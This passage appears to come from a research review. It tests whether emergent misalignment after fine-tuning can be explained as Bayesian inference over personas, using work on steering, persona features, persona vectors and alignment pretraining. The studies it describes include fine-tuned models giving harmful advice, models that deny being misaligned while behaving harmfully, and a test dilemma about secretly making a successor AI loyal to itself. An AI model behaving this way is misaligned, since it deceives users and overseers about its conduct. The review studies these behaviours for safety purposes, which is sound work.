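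At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent over this range of strengths, and adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. At the highest strength, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

These experiments show that the subspace affects broad misalignment, which a correlation could not show. However, the removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, and the score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. This is a serious drawback because the model may have lost the ability to portray any bad author, rather than just the tendency to be one. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not run the test that would distinguish between these explanations.

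Neither intervention measures the size of a Bayesian update. The injection experiment could with little extra work, because Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires the log odds of the persona to rise linearly with steering strength. The log odds of a misaligned answer rose from −5.8 to −0.2 between the second and fifth strengths. Nadaf's main statistic is the slope of the rate of misaligned answers, which does not test the formula.

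### Forecasts from the first training step

For each test question, Nadaf chose one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and defined the margin

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The product ∇M · u then predicts how the first training step will change this margin. Nadaf trained the model on insecure code and on the educational version, and measured the margins at six points up to step 375. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.77 and 0.80. It was already present at step 20 and changed little afterward.

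The margin is the log odds between two answers rather than between two authors. The forecast also distinguishes between questions better than it distinguishes between training datasets. The questions whose margins the insecure code would raise most were also those the educational code would raise most, with a correlation of 0.99, and both kinds of training raised the average margin. The accumulation account can explain an early connection equally well, since directions for unrelated behaviours may already overlap in the original weights. Such a connection therefore does not distinguish the accounts as clearly as Nadaf suggests.

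In the experiment on variety, Nadaf kept the amount of bad text at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over four subjects. Training on this mixture raised the log probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. Adding up the weight changes from four models, each trained on one subject's share, raised it by 115.6 nats, and training on harmless text about the same four subjects raised it by 115.2. The bad mixture thus added about 13 nats over either comparison, as the inference account predicts, but harmless text alone produced about nine-tenths of the full increase.

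The extra effect depends on the measure. On the full margin, which also counts changes in the aligned answers, the mixture was 9.2 nats below the summed weight changes but 6.3 nats above the harmless text. In judged answers, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models 15.4% on average, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). A model trained only on code and finance reached 41.0%. The evidence for an effect of variety therefore comes from the probabilities of prewritten answers. A difference of 13 nats spread over the many words of an answer is not the same as 13 nats of evidence about an author.

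### Loss curvature and the educational control

Nadaf found no sign of a flat direction in the weights, along which the loss would hardly change. One might expect such a direction if the model were free to switch authors, and fine-tuning could then easily move the model along it. Nadaf measured how fast a behavioural loss grows with distance from its minimum. It grows as the square of the distance at an ordinary minimum, and as a higher power along a flat direction. The measured exponent was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat direction, so it would probably have detected a real one.

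The persona directions had about 6.9 times the total curvature of random directions. If one treats the pretrained weights as the peak of a prior, the penalty for moving a distance d is ½hd², where h is the curvature, so the penalty would be about seven times as large along the persona directions as along random ones. This doesn't refute the inference account, because strong evidence can overcome a strong prior under Bayes' rule. But it rules out the explanation that a few thousand examples are enough because the prior only weakly penalizes movement along these directions. Nadaf took the directions from the weight changes of misaligned models and did not measure how they relate to the subspace in the activations.

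The educational control is a more direct problem for the inference account, because it did not reduce misalignment in Nadaf's judged answers. The test was not very sensitive, with 400 answers per model and rates below 10%. But this control is the best-known evidence for inference, and inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, depends on the same logic.

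Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning draws on an existing representation of the author, but also produces a broad drift unrelated to intention. The 7% difference between the two datasets at the first training step suggests that the drift is much the larger effect. If so, a Bayesian model of the persona would explain only a small part of what fine-tuning changes.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the relevant representations in GPT-4o without deciding beforehand what they should be. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each one.

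The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

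Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment by reinforcement learning, rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. Because a reward is only a number, the model could not have copied a broadly malicious character from the training text. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned such characters in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthened them because they made the rewarded answers more probable.

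This explanation almost amounts to Bayes' rule, and it suggests a way to estimate a likelihood ratio. If a model steered towards a persona stands in for that persona, then

log likelihood ratio of the data = surprise of the original model − surprise of the steered model

where both surprises are totals over the training answers. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues proposed the effect of steering on the loss as a guide to which datasets cause emergent misalignment. This comes closer to measuring a Bayesian quantity than showing that steering works. The estimate is imperfect, because a steering vector is not a complete character, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that steering also makes ordinary text more surprising.

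Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used a related measure on Qwen2.5 models. They measured how much the persona direction affected the loss after full fine-tuning on four datasets. Ranking the datasets by this measure gave the correct order of how much misalignment they caused, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. The result covers only the order, and testing Bayes' rule would require predicting how much the probability of the persona changed.

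Mixtures of good and bad data provide a rough test of this. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared with 75% insecure code or 25% bad health advice. But the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero.

An early internal change is consistent with log odds rising before behaviour changes. But the other 5,700 examples were good, and they should have sharply lowered the log odds of a character who always gives bad advice. A character who occasionally gives bad advice would fit the data better. Alternatively, the feature may track how much bad text the model has learned to write, without representing a belief about a single author.

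After fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure examples, 35 training steps of four secure examples each removed nearly all the misalignment. In the earlier calculation with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, the log odds of the malicious persona ended at about +39. To bring the log odds back to zero, each of the 140 secure examples would have to contribute about 0.28 nats, 28 times as much as an insecure one. A model could recover this quickly if it gave more weight to recent examples, or if it responded to superficial differences between datasets, such as the response lengths in the experiments of Rao and colleagues. They also see little evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

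### Persona vectors and character data

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a simpler method that requires only a written description of a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method generates responses with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations. Projecting the activations at the end of a prompt onto the resulting vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the response.

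Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that fine-tuning also moves activations along these vectors, and that larger shifts go with stronger expression of the trait afterwards. This correlation concerns the size of the change as well as its direction. But the shift is a distance in activation space, and nobody has established how many nats of evidence it represents. The shift is also a result of training, so it can't show whether the data justified an update of that size. Chen, Arditi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they screened training data by projecting it onto the vectors, which gives a prediction before training.

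Attempts to control training through these vectors show that a trait doesn't depend on one direction alone. In the same paper, a penalty on movement along a trait's vector failed because training changed the model along other directions that had the same effect. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering it in random directions had no such effect. This may be because training compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained when the steering stopped. Nadaf's intervention removed the subspace completely, so there was nothing for training to compensate for.

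In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence in the training data instead. They had a model instructed to be evil answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on these answers produced much more misalignment than fine-tuning on ordinary incorrect advice, which produced almost none in their two models. Training on the evil model's answers also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, whereas training on the incorrect advice lowered them.

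Persona inference predicts a difference in this direction, because an openly evil answer has a higher likelihood ratio than a mistaken one. The same difference would also be expected if models simply generalize the tone and intentions of their training answers. Su and colleagues did not estimate the likelihood ratios, so the experiment can't be used to test whether the difference was as large as persona inference predicts.

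### Old names for birds

The bird-name experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) avoids some of these problems because its training data contain nothing harmful. According to Marks and colleagues, after training on archaic bird names the model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. A general weakening of safety training could not explain this. They explain the result by saying that the names raise the probability that the Assistant lives in the 19th century.

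The result still shows only the direction in which the model changed. Accumulation could also explain it, because old bird names and old political facts occur in the same texts, so training on one might strengthen associations with the other. The two explanations are hard to separate here because a representation of "text from the 1880s" could serve as a belief about the speaker.

Dates, however, allow the strength of the evidence to be estimated independently. If a name is 20 times as common in books from the 1880s as in modern ones, its likelihood ratio is 20, or 3.0 nats. If the prior odds that the Assistant lives in that decade were one in a million, or −13.8 nats, five independent names of this kind would make the 1880s the more probable setting. An experimenter could choose names that went out of use at different times and check whether the number of states in the model's answer changed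 accordingly. The same method can't be used for malice, because there is no dated collection of malicious code.

### Personas that contradict themselves

If fine-tuning selected an existing villain persona, the model should behave like a villain in every respect. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of 350 questions and counted the questions on which the worst answer was clearly harmful. They also asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

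| Training data | Harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to pick their own answer from a pair. The financial model recognized 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code model recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

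The persona selection model can accommodate both groups, since some villains are open about being bad while others lie about it. But nobody had said in advance which datasets would produce the liars. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that harmful behaviour and self-description correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, which suggests that training can change one without the other.

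In a Bayesian model, the effect of learning about one trait on expectations about another depends on how the prior connects them. If harmfulness and self-description were independent in the prior, learning that the Assistant is harmful would not change how it describes itself. If they always went together, the models in the lower rows of the table would be impossible. An imperfect correlation could account for all six models, but an experimenter would need to measure it before training to predict the results, and the study measured only which traits changed.

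*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests whether models can still play other characters after narrow fine-tuning. Models from four families played 100 assigned characters and answered a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how consistently each character repeated its answers fell by 75% on average with insecure code and by 60% with secure code. General knowledge scores did not detectably fall. In one Qwen model, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions than before.

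These results count against pure selection, although the secure-code models show that much of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general. Part of the rest might come from competition between two characters. A model that switches between its assigned character and a malicious one could answer 1 on one occasion and 5 on another. Repeated answers that cluster around two values would support this explanation. Answers scattered over the scale would instead suggest real damage to the characters. The published measures of spread are not enough to distinguish these cases.

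Evidence conflicts on whether misaligned models share a single persona. Nadaf found that three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Li and colleagues found similarities of about 0.8 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but about zero between medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction instead lowered it to 1.3%. The models Nadaf compared were all trained on advice, so their similarity may reflect the shared format of their training data.

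Li and colleagues also appended random tokens to test questions. This changed a question's average harmfulness score by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A random token is very weak evidence about anyone's character, so a model that answered according to a stable posterior over personas should hardly react to it. Fine-tuned models evidently also respond to features of the prompt that have little to do with who is speaking.

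### General and narrow solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general solutions are more stable and efficient than narrow ones. This finding has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that small weight changes are more probable in advance than large ones, with a prior density proportional to exp(−d²/2) for a change of length d. If the general solution requires a change of length 3 and the narrow one a change of length 5, the general solution has a prior advantage of (25 − 9)/2 = 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. The narrow solution can overcome this only if the data contain at least 8 nats of evidence for it, for example from harmless conversations on other subjects. But this prior is over changes to the network's weights, so the finding doesn't show that the advantage comes from beliefs about characters.

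*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a search for narrow solutions that ordinary training might have missed. The team trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, and looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The apparent differences between runs shrank as the team tested more answers, and they found no clearly narrower solution. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its later scores on individual questions. Like the distances measured by Li and colleagues, this shows that part of the spread is predictable, but not that a persona is responsible.

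Drake and Eberstadt found that changing the training method could make fine-tuning spread less. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and takes less compute, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the rate was 0.3%. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment.

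As with the change of learning rate, a pure Bayesian account can't explain why the same examples had different effects. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that adopting the persona is a shortcut for reducing the loss when the training method has limited capacity, and that with more capacity the model can learn to write the code without the persona. In the calculation above, this means the training method changes the lengths of the two paths, and therefore the prior odds.

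*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how training under one system prompt affects behaviour under others. It measures the distance between the persona vector for each system prompt and the vector for the model's default persona. Training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a particular prompt as it would by default reduced this distance, and later fine-tuning under that prompt spread more widely. A Bayesian could read the distance as a measure of the probability that the same character speaks in both settings. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't convert distances into probabilities.

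The most quantitative result so far comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which compares how often a trait appears inside and outside the subject of the training data. In many cases the two rates followed a probit-linear relationship:

z(rate outside) = a + b × z(rate inside)

The function z converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −1.5 and b = 1, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% inside the subject would correspond to 7%, 31% and 71% outside it. The trait could therefore seem confined to its subject for much of training and then spread quickly.

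Over most of its range, z is nearly proportional to the log odds, so b can be compared with the value Bayes' rule predicts. Suppose training adds evidence for one persona, this persona always shows the trait and others never do, and a change of subject adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. The log odds inside and outside the subject would then differ by a constant, and b would be about 1. A value below 1 would mean that training changes the persona's log odds less outside the subject than inside it.

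The slope b was lower when fine-tuning changed deeper layers, which a single posterior over personas can't explain either. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* leaves the effect of depth unexplained. Steering did not reproduce the pattern, since its effect was strongest in the middle layers. Low-rank training and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, mostly left the relationship described by b intact. They reduced the spread only by reducing what the model learned about the training subject. This differs from Drake and Eberstadt's result, where the training method itself determined whether insecure code had broad effects.

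## Measuring and changing the prior over characters

The probit-linear relationship predicts one result of fine-tuning from another. To forecast both before training, a Bayesian model requires the prior probability of each persona. Behaviour is often not enough to determine these probabilities, because different priors can produce the same answers.

### When different priors fit equally well

A parameter is identifiable if no other setting fits the data equally well. In the earlier example, the hostile persona gives cynical answers 90% of the time and the helpful persona 30%. Suppose one theorist believes that the hostile persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and that each cynical answer triples them. Another believes that it starts at 1 to 300 and that each cynical answer only doubles the odds, because the model discounts the evidence. The table gives the probability that each theorist assigns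 to another cynical answer.

| Cynical answers so far | 1 to 1,000, tripling | 1 to 300, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 33.0% |
| 6 | 55.3% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 76.4% |

Over the first three answers, the predictions differ by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. An experimenter would need more than 100,000 sampled replies to detect a gap that small, but only about 50 to detect the gap after six answers. Reading the probabilities directly from the model would remove the sampling error, but not the variation between prompts.

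The shape of the prior is just as hard to determine. Let p be a persona's rate of compliance. The probability of k compliant answers in a row is the average of p^k over the prior, so a learning curve measured up to n shots determines only the first n + 1 of these averages. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally probable, the predicted compliance rates after zero, one and two compliant answers are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A prior with only two equally probable personas, which comply 21.1% and 78.9% of the time, gives the same three predictions. After ten compliant answers, however, the uniform prior predicts 92% compliance and the two-persona prior predicts 79%.

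Some differences between personas never show up in the curve, however long it is. If we divide the hostile persona into an openly hostile one and a secretly hostile one, each with half its weight and the same rate of cynical answers, every prediction about cynicism stays the same, so no amount of data on cynicism can reveal the split. The split matters when someone asks the model to describe itself. Weckauff and colleagues found this kind of variety in their harmful models, only some of which described themselves as misaligned.

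Longer curves help when the theorist has fixed the set of personas. It also helps to study several behaviours that depend on the same prior. Suppose lying is much stronger evidence of hostility than cynicism is, so the model changes character after one or two lies. An experimenter can observe the whole curve for lies, estimate the prior from it, and use that prior to work out how much evidence a cynical answer supplies. If the two curves need different priors, the theory is wrong. Arora and colleagues could check their fitted priors on GINC because its sources were equally common, but nobody knows the correct values for web text.

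The remaining option is to measure the prior separately, before giving the model any examples. The obvious measure is how often the model misbehaves, but different priors can produce the same rate. Suppose the model misbehaves 1% of the time and the hostile persona always misbehaves. If the helpful persona never does, the hostile persona's prior is 1%. If the helpful persona misbehaves 0.9% of the time, the hostile persona's prior is only about 0.1%, which is 2.3 nats lower. Asking two questions in one conversation would again separate these cases, because both answers should be bad in about 1% of conversations in the first case and 0.11% in the second. Steering can't replace this measurement because it shifts the prior without showing where it started.

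### Authors who are right about everything

Researchers can also choose the training data and see which prior results, instead of estimating an existing prior. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied how a prior connects different topics. Truthfulness, like the recklessness in the earlier example, can spread from one topic to another only if some authors tend to be right about everything. Joshi and colleagues call this group a truthful persona.

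Fine-tuning Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions raised its share of truthful replies to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Two ordinary question-answering datasets produced no such rise. When the models were tested on a second collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that truthfulness carries over to a new benchmark is therefore weaker than the evidence that untruthfulness does.

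These results can't show that the structure of the pretraining text was responsible, so Joshi and colleagues built an artificial arithmetic setting. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. Every equation began with a label for its author. In one version, two authors were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. Four more authors appeared with only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what a small transformer would predict for them on the fourth operator.

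In the first version, the network predicted that an author who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth, and that one who had been wrong would be wrong again. In the second, it predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong, apparently because the training author with the most similar record was wrong about that operator. The connections in the training data determined whether the network generalized truthfulness to the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues tested the direction of the effect, but the set-up would also allow a test of its size. A Bayesian who knew about the two groups would give a truthful author about a 90% chance of being right about the fourth operator, because truthful authors gave the true result 90% of the time on average.

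They also found evidence that the network selects among answers it has already computed. Just before the network wrote its answer, linear classifiers could read both results from its internal state, the true one with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%. For the result of an unrelated operation, accuracy never exceeded 48%. A mixture of personas would work similarly, with each component making its own prediction and the weights determining which one prevails. However, because of the author labels, the network did not have to do the harder task of recognizing an author from ordinary prose.

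### Changing how AI is portrayed

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change the prior of a full language model. They define an alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model received the unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total. Others received additional synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a dilemma and acts either well or badly.

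The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, for example in a question about whether to secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered. "Throughout" means that the documents made up about 1% of all training text, or 5.5 billion tokens. "At the end" means 0.5 billion tokens in a short final stage. The last two columns give each model's difference from the unfiltered model in log odds, calculated from these rates.

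| Training text | Misaligned choices, pretrained | Misaligned choices, post-trained | Difference, pretrained | Difference, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
| AI documents removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | −2.1 | −1.3 |
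| Aligned AI, at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | −4.5 | −1.1 |

Aligned documents throughout training still lowered the misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on a further 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. Misaligned documents throughout training made no difference on these questions. The way text portrays AI evidently affects what a model predicts an AI will do, even in dilemmas the model hasn't read about.

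The effect sizes don't match a simple count of good and bad portrayals. If the prior were just the proportion of portrayals in which an AI behaves badly, the fall from 44.7% to 9.2% would mean that the synthetic documents outweighed the original ones by 3.9 to 1. An equal weight of misaligned documents should then have raised the rate to about 89%, but it rose only to 50.8%. Aligned documents also had about twice the effect on the pretrained model's log odds when they came at the end of training, with one-eleventh as many tokens, whereas an ideal learner that treated the documents as evidence about a fixed character would ignore their order.

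Not every kind of good example worked. Public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI companion had much less effect than documents about high-stakes dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or that a small model can't generalize from everyday kindness to high-stakes choices. On this evidence, the documents mainly taught the models how an AI acts in a certain kind of situation. If the models had relied on a prior over general characters, we would expect the stories to have had more effect.

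Post-training provides a stricter test. Every model received the same two million example conversations and the same preference training. If this training were the same evidence for each model, Bayes' rule would add the same amount to the log odds of a misaligned persona in every model, and the gaps between models would stay the same. But the gap for aligned documents at the end of training shrank from 4.5 to 1.1. Some change in the gaps would be compatible with Bayes' rule, because the log odds of a choice equal those of a persona only if one persona always makes that choice and the other never does.

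The model trained on misaligned documents throughout started above the unfiltered model and finished below it. The reversal also appeared when the model was told it was an AI assistant (26.8% against 41.0%). This is harder to explain, because with two fixed personas and the same evidence, the model with the higher prior must keep the higher posterior. Tice and colleagues mention earlier work in which exposure to bad behaviour during pretraining made that behaviour easier to remove later. In Bayesian terms, the documents may have taught the model to distinguish a misaligned AI from an aligned one more clearly, making each post-training example stronger evidence against the misaligned one. Pretraining would then have changed the likelihoods as well as the prior.

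Aligned documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of the post-trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned, with no consistent advantage for any kind of pretraining. A Bayesian would expect this result because the aligned documents left a difference of just 1.3 nats after post-training. If each bad example had a likelihood ratio of 1.01, as in the earlier calculation, about 130 of the several thousand examples would cancel that difference.

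Ordinary further training erased less, and the models kept their levels of alignment through a long round of fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a less durable effect from a smaller intervention. About 3,000 synthetic documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of compassion for animals to 77%, compared with 40% for training on question-and-answer pairs, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Examples unrelated to compassion have a likelihood ratio of one, so a Bayesian learner would have kept the advantage. The amount of text may explain the difference, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million tokens of documents and Tice and colleagues used between 0.5 and 5.5 billion.

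### Tracing features to villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with features that cause misalignment and looking for the kind of text they came from. The training data for the four models they studied was not public, so they used a million documents from an open web corpus instead. For each of 23 features that produced misalignment under steering, they ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the feature.

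The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on all kinds of subjects. Fine-tuning the models on the top thousand documents for each feature made the feature more active in 21 of the 23 cases. This links the features to certain kinds of content, but a document can activate a feature without having helped create it.

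Vetter and colleagues then tried to use this material to cause misalignment. For one dataset, they kept the human-written documents, removed web formatting and added a suitable user request before each one. For the other, a language model wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate. The last column covers only coherent answers and is calculated from the other two.

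| Model and data | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, human-written | 2.3% | 73.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2, synthetic | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3, human-written | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3, synthetic | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents do not reliably cause coherent misalignment, whereas synthetic pairs based on the same content do. The content still matters, because the odds of misalignment were 2.3 times lower with synthetic pairs based on randomly chosen documents. But part of the difference between human-written and synthetic data comes from incoherence. Among coherent answers, Gemma 2 was no less misaligned after training on human-written text than after training on synthetic pairs, though that result rests on about six misaligned answers. At the lowest learning rate, Gemma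 3 gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time after training on either dataset.

For the part of the difference that remains, a likelihood based only on content is not enough. A page about a villain may be just as villainous as a synthetic answer, but it is weaker evidence about the Assistant, who might only be reproducing the page. The likelihood therefore needs another hidden variable, which records whether the Assistant is speaking in its own voice. Let R be the likelihood ratio of a text if the Assistant is speaking for itself. If it is merely reproducing the text, the ratio is one. Let w be the probability, for a harmless Assistant, that a given text is in its own voice. If this choice of voice is equally common for both personas, then

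likelihood ratio = 1 + w × (R − 1)

With R = 1.02 and w = 1, a thousand texts supply 19.8 nats, enough to raise a persona with prior odds of one in a million to a probability above 99%. With w = 0.1, they supply only 2.0 nats, and the persona remains very improbable. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

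The value of w could depend on the question-and-answer form or on phrasing typical of a language model, and their experiment changed both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some evidence that the form matters more. Fine-tuning on chemistry answers that people had written on a public question site caused broad misalignment, so phrasing typical of a model isn't necessary for it. Answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, as persona inference predicts. But the most popular answers caused some too, and it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would be evidence of a bad character. Fine-tuning on a new style may also simply weaken earlier safety training.

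### Forecasts made before training

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have estimated a persona's prior probability before training and used it to numerically predict how a fine-tuned model would behave. Several studies come close. Nadaf extracted a subspace from a model before fine-tuning, but it is a direction in the model's activations and doesn't give a probability. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* fitted its probit-linear relationship to some models and used it to predict others. The predictions explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, but they require the rate of the trait within the training subject, which can be measured only after fine-tuning.

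*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared pretrained and fine-tuned models' answers to the same questions. Where the pretrained model's answers were more harmful, the fine-tuned model's tended to be as well, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. The pretrained model's harmfulness scores thus explain about 9% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's scores across questions.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to predict which failures fine-tuning will cause. The team fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model. They were tested on models and datasets they had not been fitted to. Leading language models did poorly when asked for this probability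 directly, and some did no better than chance.

Chen, Lee and colleagues got better results by combining four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this kind of failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, as rated by a language model that has read the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any of the failures
- how often the model already shows the failure before fine-tuning

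When a case where the failure increased was paired with one where it did not, the forecast probability was higher for the first 80% of the time. The forecasts' average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, the actual frequency of increases.

A logistic regression adds weighted terms to obtain log odds, just as Bayes' rule does, and the fourth number resembles a prior. That number was only a weak signal, and the dataset mattered far more than the model. This is weak evidence against the Bayesian account, because the forecasts concern an increase over the model's starting rate, and as Marks argued in reply to Gao, the starting rate matters little for whether an increase occurs. The regression differs from Bayes' rule, however, because Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to past results instead of deriving them from likelihoods, and its output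 is the probability of an increase rather than its size.

A Bayesian forecast of the size would need precise inputs. In the earlier calculation for insecure code, 18 nats of evidence gave the malicious persona a final probability of 6%. With 19 nats it would be 15%, and with 21 it would be 56%. To forecast the rate to within a factor of about two, an experimenter would have to know the prior log odds and the total evidence to within about a nat, which requires knowing how much evidence fine-tuning gets from each example. The experiments with synthetic documents can move a model's log odds by several nats, but nobody has yet calibrated them well enough to predict by how much.
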